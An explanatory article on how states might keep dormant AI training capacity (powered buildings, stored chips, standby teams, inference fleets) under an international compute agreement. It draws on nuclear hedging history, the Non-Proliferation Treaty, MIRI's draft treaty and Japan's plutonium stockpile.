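# How States Could Keep Dormant AI Capacity Under a Compute Agreement

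## What hedging means and what a compute agreement would limit

In arms control, hedging means keeping the ability to build a weapon that one has promised not to build. The idea comes from nuclear policy, where a country can run reactors, train engineers and accumulate enriched uranium or plutonium under inspection, and so come within months of a bomb without openly breaking a treaty. A compute agreement is a treaty or other arrangement between states that limits the computing power used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or halts such training. A state could hedge under one by keeping finished data centers, chips in storage and staff who know how to use them, while observing every limit. If the agreement failed, that state would start well ahead of one that had kept nothing.

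No compute agreement exists, so the debate about hedging under one is partly about how to design it. A government may accept a limit more readily if it knows that its reserve capacity would let it recover if the limit collapsed. But its rivals will also see that reserve, and may conclude that the government expects the limit to collapse or is planning to make it collapse.

### Latent capability and hedging

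A latent capability is the material, sites, skills and organization a state could use to build something prohibited that it has not built. A state hedges when it deliberately keeps or improves a latent capability so that it could build faster if it later decided to.

The political scientist Scott Sagan defined nuclear hedging in 2011 as deliberate government action "to make a nuclear weapons program easier in the future". *Dynamic institutionalization*, an article on Japan's nuclear industry, quotes and adopts this definition. Ariel Levite, a former senior official of Israel's atomic energy commission, had earlier asked in *Never Say Never Again* why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that people feared in the 1960s never appeared. He found that many governments had turned back, held back or hedged, and described hedging as a national strategy between pursuing the bomb and giving it up.

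Sagan defines hedging as an act, while Levite defines it as a strategy that a government maintains over time. A ministry that buys spare transformers for an idle site in order to be ready has hedged in Sagan's sense, but in Levite's sense the purchase is at most evidence of a strategy. Levite's definition also covers a state that abandons a weapons program halfway and keeps what it has built, even if it adds nothing afterwards. The difference matters for a compute agreement because inspectors can look for acts, but rival governments worry about the strategy.

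Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, add a third term, "threshold", and define the other two more narrowly. They use "latency" for capability that a state accumulates without meaning to create a weapons option, "hedging" for capability it builds up while choosing to hold back, and "threshold" for a state that could have a nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They compare the process to climbing a mountain, where casual hikers share the lower trail with people who intend to reach the summit, and nobody can tell the two groups apart by their position. Outsiders usually learn about a state's capability first and its intention later, if ever. That is a good reason to prefer the neutral sense of latent capability, which covers both accidental and deliberate capability.

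A state with latent capability is hedging only if it keeps that capability on purpose, in case the agreement breaks down. For example, two states might join a compute agreement with identical data centers, each with power and cooling connected but no chips inside. A cloud company built the first state's data center for customers who never came. A ministry paid for the second state's so that engineers could install chips within weeks if the agreement broke down. Both states have the same latent capability, and an inspector would write the same report on each building, but only the second state is hedging. If the first state's government later noticed what it had and quietly paid the company to keep the power contract, it would be hedging too, without any new construction.

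Foreign analysts have misjudged such cases in both directions. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that alarmist intelligence estimates attributed a desire for nuclear weapons to states that had little or none. *Dynamic institutionalization* makes that argument about Japan, which it describes as having the technology but not hedging. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, recalls that Iraq's covert program turned out after the 1991 Gulf War to be much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated.

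### Breakout and the time left to respond

Breakout is a party's move from compliance to the prohibited activity, whether or not it first withdraws from the agreement. It can happen openly or covertly. The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, distinguishes overt nuclear breakout from "sneak-out", in which a state makes bomb material at an undeclared site, and from "creep-out", in which it slowly raises production at inspected sites so that it can later make an overt dash. Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran all tried to sneak out and were caught before they succeeded. A sneak-out from a compute agreement would rely on hidden chips. In a creep-out, a state might fill lawful data centers with many more chips than their declared work requires.

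Breakout time runs from the decision to break out to the prohibited result. The response window is the time in which other parties can still act on a breakout before its advantage becomes decisive. If the prohibited result is itself decisive, a simple subtraction connects them:

response window = breakout time − time to detection

Suppose a state decides to break out at the start of January, its rivals find out at the start of April, and the forbidden AI model is ready at the start of October. The breakout time is nine months and the response window is six. If empty buildings and stored chips cut the breakout time to four months, and detection still takes three, the window shrinks to one month. The preparations cut the breakout time by a little over half but the window by five sixths, which is why rivals might worry about preparations that look modest. This calculation is crude because it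 leaves out the months a finished model may take to yield a military or economic advantage, which also count as part of the window.

The nuclear record gives reason for some suspicion about estimates of breakout time. Sagan defines latency as how quickly a state could develop a weapon from its present technology if it chose to, and he shows how badly scholars have measured it. One widely used index scored countries on factors such as nitric acid production and car manufacture, but not on whether they had bomb material. It ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea for 2001, five years before North Korea tested a nuclear device. Technical studies did better but still disagreed, though they assumed different starting points. Albert Wohlstetter's team estimated in 1977 that a state already holding the material could build a bomb within a year. Robert Harney and colleagues calculated in 2006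 that a state starting from a prototype enrichment plant would need about 216 weeks. Both studies drew on American experience, which another country's bureaucracy might not match. Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is probably illusory. The index's failure is the more useful warning for AI, because it shows that an estimate has to start from the scarce ingredient, which for large training runs is chips and the power to run them, rather than from how advanced a country's industry looks overall.

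### Why computation is the quantity to limit

AI systems improve through better algorithms, which spread easily because they are ideas, and through more computation, which needs hardware that inspectors can find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that AI chips are expensive and specialized and that frontier developers need thousands of them. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every mental task, as a threat to human survival. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal describes a narrow supply chain in which Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

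A training cap is the largest amount of computation an agreement allows for training one model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP measures total computation, not speed. Hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the computing power of one Nvidia H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

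A cap in FLOP limits what a state may do, but how soon the state could exceed the cap depends largely on its stock of H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If a training run gets useful work out of 40 percent of that, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 1,600 would take about 18 days.

Training produces a model by using chips to process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights unchanged, to answer a question or write a program. The same chips can usually do both, which matters for hedging because a data center that lawfully answers customers' questions also has the main resource needed for a prohibited training run. Inspectors would have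 to tell the two uses apart. One method MIRI suggests is to restrict the bandwidth of the connections between chips, because large training runs depend on fast links.

Computation is still only a proxy for the AI capability that the drafters want to limit. As algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model, so a cap becomes less restrictive every year unless the parties lower it.

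### Three designs

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the earliest of the three and is now mainly of historical interest. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. States would prohibit the development, deployment, possession and use of any system above it, including military systems. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could continue if they showed that they followed safety rules, and below 10^21 the treaty would add no rules based on compute. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computation they took. Read literally, the ban on use would also have required shutting down some finished models, such as GPT-4, which was released that year and by MIRI's account had taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The parties would review the threshold at least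 once a year. Once the treaty was in place, they would negotiate the creation of an international agency to check compliance.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft agreement in November 2025, with the United States and China as the proposed founding parties. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the training limit. States would also restrict research that makes training cheaper or more powerful, and would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities. Existing models and narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would keep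 running. A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to keep it from leaving with the capacity to build superintelligence.

AI 2040 Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, lets training continue. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, presents it as a scenario of what the United States ought to do. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Washington and Beijing take joint control of new chip production, locate existing chips and move them into data centers that each side can audit. Companies keep training and selling models there, under a ceiling on capability that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and spend roughly ten years making AI safe. The group estimates that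 the search would miss 1.5 percent of existing chips, and that a cheater would need more than a decade to turn those chips into a decisive advantage. If that is right, other states would have years to respond to this form of cheating. The estimate doesn't cover what a party could do by seizing the declared chips on its own soil.

Under MIRI's draft, teams skilled at very large training runs would lose their lawful work, so a government that kept such a team together would have to explain why. Plan A would let these teams keep working openly, and the capability available for a breakout would grow each time the ceiling rose.

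### What a state could keep ready

Dormant capacity means physical assets that could support prohibited training but are unused or lawfully used for something else. With the people to operate them, they make up four kinds of asset:

- A powered shell is a finished data-center building with electricity and cooling connected but no computing equipment installed.
- A reserve stock consists of chips or components in storage, whether their owner hides them, declares them or holds them by agreement, as in the "cold storage" of AI 2040.
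- A standby team is a group of engineers and managers who do permitted work and could start a large training run at short notice.
- A civilian program with a second use, such as a scientific supercomputer or a commercial service running finished models, occupies chips and staff that a government could redirect to prohibited training.

### Where diplomacy stands

As of late November 2026, no states had agreed to cap or halt AI training. Scher and colleagues conceded when they published their draft that the political will to do so did not exist. Talks between the United States and China since then have had narrower aims.

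In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". President Trump prefers "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so its use does not mean that the governments are negotiating about superintelligence in MIRI's sense. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the governments to set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said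 at a council panel that the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there, with aims that included sharing good practice in testing advanced models. It is not clear whether the leaders' meeting was the promised November round. The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The headline of BigGo Finance's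 *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, but its wording comes from a minor outlet and should be treated with caution.

None of these reported commitments limits training or requires either country to count its chips. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips days before the summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see the new restrictions as a test of the détente. The two leaders expect to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

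## Where lawful preparation ends and violation begins

A state that stops just short of what a treaty forbids has broken no rule, so how much it can hedge depends on how early the prohibition starts. If a treaty bans only the finished weapon, a state can lawfully do everything that comes before it. A ban that includes preparation covers more hedging, but also a good deal of civilian work that looks the same from outside.

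### "Manufacture" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on July 1, 1968 and entered into force on March 5, 1970 (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, 2016). Article II commits states without nuclear weapons not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as states exercise it in line with Articles I and II. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

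Together these articles allow a state to lawfully come close to building a bomb. It can enrich uranium under inspection for its power reactors, give notice, and three months later own an enrichment plant that the treaty no longer covers. Article X does not require it to dismantle the plant first. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving and tested a nuclear device in 2006, though other states had accused it of cheating well before it left. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), in a lecture on the treaty, traces this gap to the middle of the negotiations, when the drafters turned to the superpowers' arsenals. They largely left undefined whether the right to peaceful energy covered making nuclear explosive fuels, and they made withdrawal relatively easy.

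The negotiators had considered banning preparation as well as manufacture. According to Shaker's (2016) history of the negotiations, the Soviet draft of September 1965 would have barred states without nuclear weapons from preparing to manufacture them. The American draft, as amended in March 1966, barred states only from helping others prepare, so a state could have prepared on its own. The final treaty contains neither ban. Shaker concludes that a state may even receive outside help with activities that fall short of manufacture.

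Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden at the talks, compared manufacture to a long ladder and asked on which rung a ban would be reasonable and feasible. She hoped to find one somewhere in the middle. A ban on the last step would come too late, and a ban on the first would mean outsiders probing politicians' early thoughts and scientists' laboratory research, which she considered difficult and undesirable.

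Governments with advanced nuclear industries wanted the ban to apply only to the later steps toward a weapon. In November 1967 Switzerland told the American and Soviet co-chairmen that it read "manufacture" as excluding uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium extraction and heavy-water production for civilian purposes. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, had told parliament in April that his country would accept nothing that hindered the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and that its future as a modern industrial state depended on such use.

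Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not only permits peaceful nuclear programs but also commits the parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for them. The August 1967 draft mentioned only information, and equipment and materials were added after Nigeria and Italy proposed amendments. A state can therefore build up its latent capability with its rivals' help.

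### The Foster criteria

The best-known American answer came in 1968 from William Foster, director of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in response to questions at the Senate's hearings on the treaty. He offered no complete definition of manufacture, which the United States thought impossible to write at the time. His general observations later became known as the Foster criteria, and Shaker quotes them at length:

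- If the facts indicate that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive device, they "would tend to show non-compliance".
- Building an experimental prototype counts as manufacture, and so does producing components that are relevant only to a nuclear explosive.
- Enriching uranium, or stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful program, is not in itself a violation if the work is under safeguards, the inspections that Article III requires. Foster also cleared plutonium-fueled power reactors, fast breeder reactors and research on metallic plutonium, again under safeguards.
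- Safeguards help to allay suspicion, but they do not settle whether an activity complies.

On this reading, manufacture begins well before final assembly. A state whose workshop casts a part with no civilian use has violated the treaty even if it never builds a bomb. For equipment with two uses, legality depends on purpose, which makes the criteria hard to apply to hedging. A state that enriches uranium to have the option of a bomb has not decided to acquire one. Its critics can argue that keeping the option is itself a weapons purpose, and its lawyers can reply that a plan that depends on a future decision is not yet a purpose. Foster's answer supports either side, and it was one government's interpretation, not treaty text. Iran's defense of its enrichment program under Article IV has faced the same difficulty.

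The test for single-use components would also catch very little under a compute agreement, because chips, power connections and cooling systems all have ordinary uses. The closest thing to a single-use component might be software written for a training run above the cap, which a state could keep on a single disk.

### The general purpose criterion

The general purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, classifies every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, agriculture, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose.

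Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and a precursor of mustard gas. An ink manufacturer may hold what its production needs, but it would have trouble explaining fifty years' supply. If a government held thiodiglycol for a weapons program, even one barrel would be a chemical weapon.

This wording covers substances that nobody thought to list. The convention's schedules of named chemicals did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, but the criterion already applied to them when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The rule on quantities also gives inspectors something to measure, which the Foster criteria do not. The criterion still leaves latent capability in place, because a country with a large pesticide industry keeps the plants and chemists it would need to make weapons.

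### MIRI's draft, article by article

MIRI's draft sets numerical caps where the NPT relies on a verb whose meaning is disputed. Scher and colleagues argue that such caps prevent arguments over wording, and they cite the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

Under Article IV, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical body can authorize larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology, but either country can veto them. Article II presumes that any unauthorized AI development in breach of Article IV is aimed at superintelligence, so the other parties don't have to prove a purpose. But the presumption applies only once a state has broken a limit, so it doesn't cover preparation.

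Article V gives each state 120 days to find and register its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and move them into monitored facilities. The state must update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, it must give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction.

Article VI requires inspectors to track new chips from fabrication to installation, and halts production at any plant they cannot monitor. Its last paragraph, the draft's most direct measure against hedging, allows the Executive Council to cap annual chip production to prevent any state from stockpiling chips so it could reach superintelligence sooner after withdrawing. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either country could block a cap that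 hurt its own industry.

Article VII keeps inspectors or monitoring equipment on site to check what the chips are doing. Article VIII limits research to keep better algorithms from undermining the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 2.7 × 10^25. Article IX enforces the research limits by allowing interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, and auditors inside organizations that used to do AI research.

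### Four assets under the draft

The draft does not mention empty buildings with power. Its definition of AI hardware includes power supplies and cooling equipment, but the duty to declare applies only to chips, so a state could build any number of these buildings without declaring them. Article I forbids activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, but only as the agreement describes them, and none of the articles on training, chips or research describes a building.

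Boxed chips are lawful if the state declares them. More than 16 H100-equivalents in one warehouse count as a cluster even if they are not connected, because the definition includes chips that are merely in the same place. Hiding them would be a violation, but once they are registered, the state could apparently keep them in their boxes for years, since the draft sets no deadline for installing chips and no ceiling on the total stock. A state would gain little by splitting up the stock to avoid registration. The 1,600 H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days would need 100 separate sites to stay within the limit, and Article V forbids breaking up clusters to evade it.

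The draft also allows a training team to be retained, though under observation. No article limits whom a company may employ, but Article VIII forbids funding, supervising or teaching banned research, which would take away much of the team's former work. Its members could still practice on approved runs below 10^24 FLOP, or on larger ones if the technical body granted an exception. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for incentives. Paying experts to do harmless work is sensible nonproliferation policy, but a ministry that wanted to keep the option of resuming banned work would also do it.

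The agreement expressly allows an inference fleet of any size, though the council's production cap may limit it indirectly. The operator must switch the chips off if nobody can verify what they are doing. Allowing these fleets leaves states much more latent capability than not regulating buildings does, because a fleet already has the chips that a shell lacks. The MIRI researchers acknowledge, in both the conference version of the paper and the full draft, the worry that existing chips make breakout too quick. They estimate that if states dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because today's AI services are useful and they are optimistic that verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

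A state that obeyed all these rules could still be attacked. Article XII allows "protective actions", including military strikes on AI hardware, where there is credible evidence that a state "imminently intends" to carry out prohibited work. If a government kept empty shells, registered chips and a retained team in one province, its rivals might treat the combination as evidence of intent, even though each part was lawful. The legality of using force therefore depends on a state's purpose, even though the draft defines most violations without reference to it.

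### What a state may take with it

A second version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Among other differences, it has no production cap, and it restricts research on making AI more efficient to run, as well as to train. A retained team might therefore not be allowed to make a chatbot run faster.

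The draft agreement's withdrawal article borrows the NPT's language about extraordinary events and supreme interests but changes the terms. During the twelve-month notice period, a departing state would have to either hand over all its covered clusters and "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) or make them permanently inoperable. The NPT, by contrast, lets a departing state keep its enrichment plant.

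That would remove the most valuable part of a hedge, if the state complied. But the assets include equipment for making advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything at the 28-nanometer level or finer. Manufacturers use 28-nanometer technology for ordinary components in cars and household electronics. China or the United States would have to give up or wreck much of its semiconductor industry to leave lawfully, and it is hard to imagine either doing so. A government determined to leave would probably keep everything and break the agreement. The clause might still be useful, because a refusal to hand over chips would warn the other states and give them legal grounds to act. The clause does not specifically cover empty buildings, grid connections or staff, so a state planning for withdrawal would have reason to invest in those.

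### Limiting acts, items or purposes

Drafters can prohibit an act, an item or a purpose. MIRI's draft mostly combines limits on acts (training runs and research) with controls on items (chips). The table applies a simple rule of each kind to the same four assets.

| Asset | Act: no training above 10^24 FLOP | Item: declare all large chip stocks and keep them under a ceiling | Purpose: hold nothing intended for prohibited training |
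|---|---|---|---|
| Empty powered building | Lawful | Lawful, unless the list includes buildings | Unlawful if the state keeps it for breakout |
| Boxed chips | Lawful | Lawful if declared and under the ceiling | Suspect if the quantity exceeds any civilian need |
| Retained training team | Lawful | Outside the rule | Unlawful if its purpose is to restart training |
| Large inference fleet | Lawful | Lawful if declared and under the ceiling | Lawful if its size fits demand for the service |

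A limit on acts bans only the largest training runs and leaves every form of preparation lawful. Its terms are the least restrictive for civilian users, who may own whatever they like. But other states would want to check that no such run was under way, so owners of large clusters would have to let inspectors monitor their work.

Inspectors can count the items an agreement limits, but a hedging state can spend its money on whatever the list omits. Such a limit also burdens owners who pose little threat. MIRI's draft gives three eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. A university laboratory with those 24 chips would have to keep them in a declared facility, accept monitoring and wait for approval before moving them to another campus. A longer list that included buildings and electrical transformers would close some gaps, but it would also cover companies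 that have nothing to do with AI.

Only a limit on purposes would cover hedging itself, including the use of assets that the drafters had not foreseen. It would also leave the most room for dispute, since a government can give a civilian explanation for nearly anything. The chemical convention's quantity test would narrow the dispute by requiring an operator's buildings and chips to be in proportion to the service it provides. But demand for AI services is much harder to predict than demand for ink. A cloud company that builds two years ahead of demand would have to defend its sales forecasts to foreign inspectors, and if the forecasts proved too optimistic, its empty halls would look like a violation.

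## How Japan and other states have kept a nuclear option open

For decades, Japan has tried to limit its plutonium by promising to hold none without a specific use. Its governments first planned to use it mainly as fuel for a new kind of reactor, but the reactor failed, and plutonium accumulated despite the promise. Officials in Tokyo attribute the stock to energy policy, while specialists in Beijing calculate how many warheads it could make. Scholars disagree about whether any Japanese government planned to keep a nuclear option.

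### The plutonium and the reason for it

Two industrial processes can supply the material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 percent in natural uranium to around 5 percent for most power reactors, or around 90 percent for weapons. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium that has formed in it. Japan has invested in both. *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* (Samuels and Schoff, 2013) described it as the only state without nuclear weapons that had the full range of fuel-cycle capabilities.

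Japan's official reason for recovering plutonium is energy security, since it has little fuel of its own. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Outlook for the Nuclear Fuel Cycle toward the Next Generation* presents a closed fuel cycle, in which recovered plutonium goes back into reactors, as basic policy. The original plan relied on fast breeder reactors, which produce more fissile material than they consume. Japan's prototype, Monju, ran for less than a year in total before the government gave up on it in 2016. Utilities can also burn plutonium in ordinary reactors as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. But only 15 of Japan's 54 reactors have restarted since the 2011 Fukushima disaster, according to Antena 3's *Japonia a repornit cea mai mare centrală nucleară din lume*, a Romanian article based on Associated Press reporting.

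Most of the remaining plan depends on Rokkasho, a village in the far north of Japan's main island. It has a working centrifuge enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant that was due to open in 1997. The current target is March 2027, the end of fiscal 2026, with a MOX fuel plant to follow in fiscal 2027 (Jiji Press, *Japan White Paper Highlights Importance of Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, 2026). The site already holds 2,968 tons of used fuel, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant*.

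Japan held 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). About 9.9 tons were in Japan. The rest was in Britain (about 21.7 tons) and France (about 12.8 tons), where plants had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract. Japan separated no plutonium that year and loaded none into a reactor, but the amount inside the country rose by 1.3 tons because France shipped MOX fuel to the Takahama power station. The total had been 44.3 tons at the end of 2011.

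A government that decided to build nuclear weapons could quickly use only the plutonium on its own soil. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms, so the 9.9 tons in Japan would be enough for more than 1,200. Dai Huaicheng of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association counts the whole 44.4 tons and estimates several thousand warheads, according to 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*. Neither figure accounts for the condition of the material. Much of the domestic stock is MOX powder or finished fuel, from which chemists would first have to extract the plutonium. About two thirds of that plutonium is fissile, while bomb designers prefer more than 90 percent. The U.S. Department of Energy has concluded that such reactor-grade plutonium can still make reliable weapons, but Samuels and Schoff expect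 that using it would make the work harder and slower.

### A promise to hold no surplus

The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) restated in March that Japan holds no plutonium without a specific purpose and that it intends to reduce its stockpile under a 2018 policy. Utilities and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state research body, must publish their plans for using plutonium every year. The requirement for a specific purpose resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, except that Japan wrote its own rule and judges its own compliance.

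The rule has not been demanding. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026) assigns 3.6 tons of plutonium to an experimental fast reactor called Joyo. The agency expects the reactor to use none of it through fiscal 2028 and eventually about 0.1 tons a year. That is 36 years' supply, which would be hard to defend to a foreign inspector who was judging quantity. The IAEA instead checks whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful activities, and in June 2026 it again concluded that all of Japan's had. Matsukubo complains in *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as of Dec. 31, 2024)* that since 2022 the official figures have merged the holdings of different operators, which makes them harder for outsiders to check.

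Japan's need for somewhere to put used fuel is an ordinary reason to keep the reprocessing program going, even though it makes little economic sense. Cooling pools at the country's power stations were almost 80 percent full in December 2025, and the Rokkasho plant is the main place for the fuel to go. If reprocessing is abandoned, a 1998 agreement with the local authorities may require the operator to remove the fuel already there, which could send thousands of tons back to reactor sites with little room for it. But if the plant opens and runs at full capacity, it would separate several tons of plutonium a year, and Japan's stockpile would shrink only if reactors burned more than that.

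### What governments studied and said

Japanese governments have long maintained that the constitution permits nuclear weapons. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi, who thought such weapons were necessary for influence in the world, had his legal bureau declare that Japan could possess them for self-defense. Shinzo Abe said the same in a 2002 speech, and his first government told parliament in 2006 that the weapons would be constitutional if Japan kept them to the minimum needed for self-defense. But the Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato also announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan does not possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons, though he privately called them "nonsense". The principles are national policy but do not have the force of law.

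After China tested its first bomb in 1964, and as Japan was deciding whether to join the NPT, Japanese officials secretly studied the option of building nuclear weapons. A 1968 study dealt mainly with technical and economic feasibility, and a 1970 study with strategy and diplomacy. Both became public in the 1990s, as did a third study from 1995. None of the three recommended a weapons program, because each found that the disadvantages would outweigh the benefits (Albessard 2026, *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*).

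Two other documents are clearer evidence that Japanese officials wanted to keep a nuclear option. A 1969 foreign ministry policy study said that, whether or not Japan joined the NPT, "we will keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons". In a 1971 memorandum on Japan's future forces, Takuya Kubo, a senior defense official, argued that a Japanese bomb would have little military value, since the country was too small and crowded to survive a nuclear exchange and its enemies would doubt its threats. Yet he wanted Japan to be able to develop a considerable nuclear force at any time, chiefly to influence the United States. He expected that Washington would then worry about proliferation and maintain its alliance with Japan, including extended deterrence, the American promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary.

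Some politicians have defended civilian reactors in similar terms. When the industry risked closure after Fukushima, the defense minister Satoshi Morimoto called nuclear power the basis of a "latent deterrent". Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister who became prime minister in 2024, wanted to keep the reactors because they would let Japan make a warhead quickly.

### Why estimates run from months to a decade

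Japan's rockets account for part of its reputation. Its main launchers, the H-II family, burn liquid fuel, which suits missiles poorly because crews generally have to load it shortly before launch. But Japanese engineers have built solid-fuel rockets since 1956. One of these, the M-V, could lift 1.8 tons. The space agency retired it in 2006 to save money, over the objections of some members of parliament who saw a military use for it. A smaller solid-fuel rocket, the Epsilon, first flew in 2013. None of these rockets was designed to bring a warhead back through the atmosphere onto a target, although Japan controlled the re-entry of an upper stage in 2011.

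According to Samuels and Schoff, Japan in 2013 had no experience in designing bombs or warheads, nowhere to test them safely, no nuclear command system and no intelligence service able to hide such weapons from a first strike. It also seemed to lack deep experience of plutonium metallurgy. But its civilian researchers were expert in shock physics, high-speed radiography and shaping explosives, all of which bear on weapons design. Samuels and Schoff considered highly enriched uranium a more likely route than reactor-grade plutonium, and Rokkasho's centrifuges could in principle produce it. Albessard gave a similar list in 2026 and added that the closed fuel cycle was still not fully working.

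Published estimates of Japan's breakout time range from six months or less to at least a decade, largely because they refer to different capabilities. Some analysts estimate the time needed to build one bomb, which depends mainly on fissile material and a workable design. A secret 2006 government study estimated that trial production of a warhead small enough for a missile was at least three to five years away. Other analysts consider a force that could survive an attack and strike back, which for Japan would probably mean missile submarines. Japan meets Levite and Dalton's definition of a threshold state by the shortest estimates but falls far short of it by the longest. An estimate of breakout time from a compute agreement would also have to specify the capability being sought.

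A state that needs years to build a usable nuclear force is vulnerable to interference in the meantime. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026) argue in *Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance* that China would have reason to interrupt a Japanese program and could do so through trade sanctions, pressure around disputed islands or, in the extreme, a missile strike. China's own arsenal grew from about 200 warheads to about 600 between 2020 and 2025, so even a finished Japanese force would start far behind. Albessard finds it inconceivable that Japan could build a bomb without its neighbors noticing. On this view, building one would be most dangerous in a crisis in which American protection had become doubtful, which is also when Japan might be justified in doing it.

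### Whether Japan meant to hedge

Levite defined a hedging state as one that maintains, or at least appears to maintain, the ability to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly from its own technical resources, within several weeks to a few years. In its most advanced form, hedging includes plants that can make fissile material and people who could turn it into an explosive. Levite called Japan the most salient example. Because appearing to have the ability is enough, his definition also fits a government that has no plan to build weapons but is content for others to think it might.

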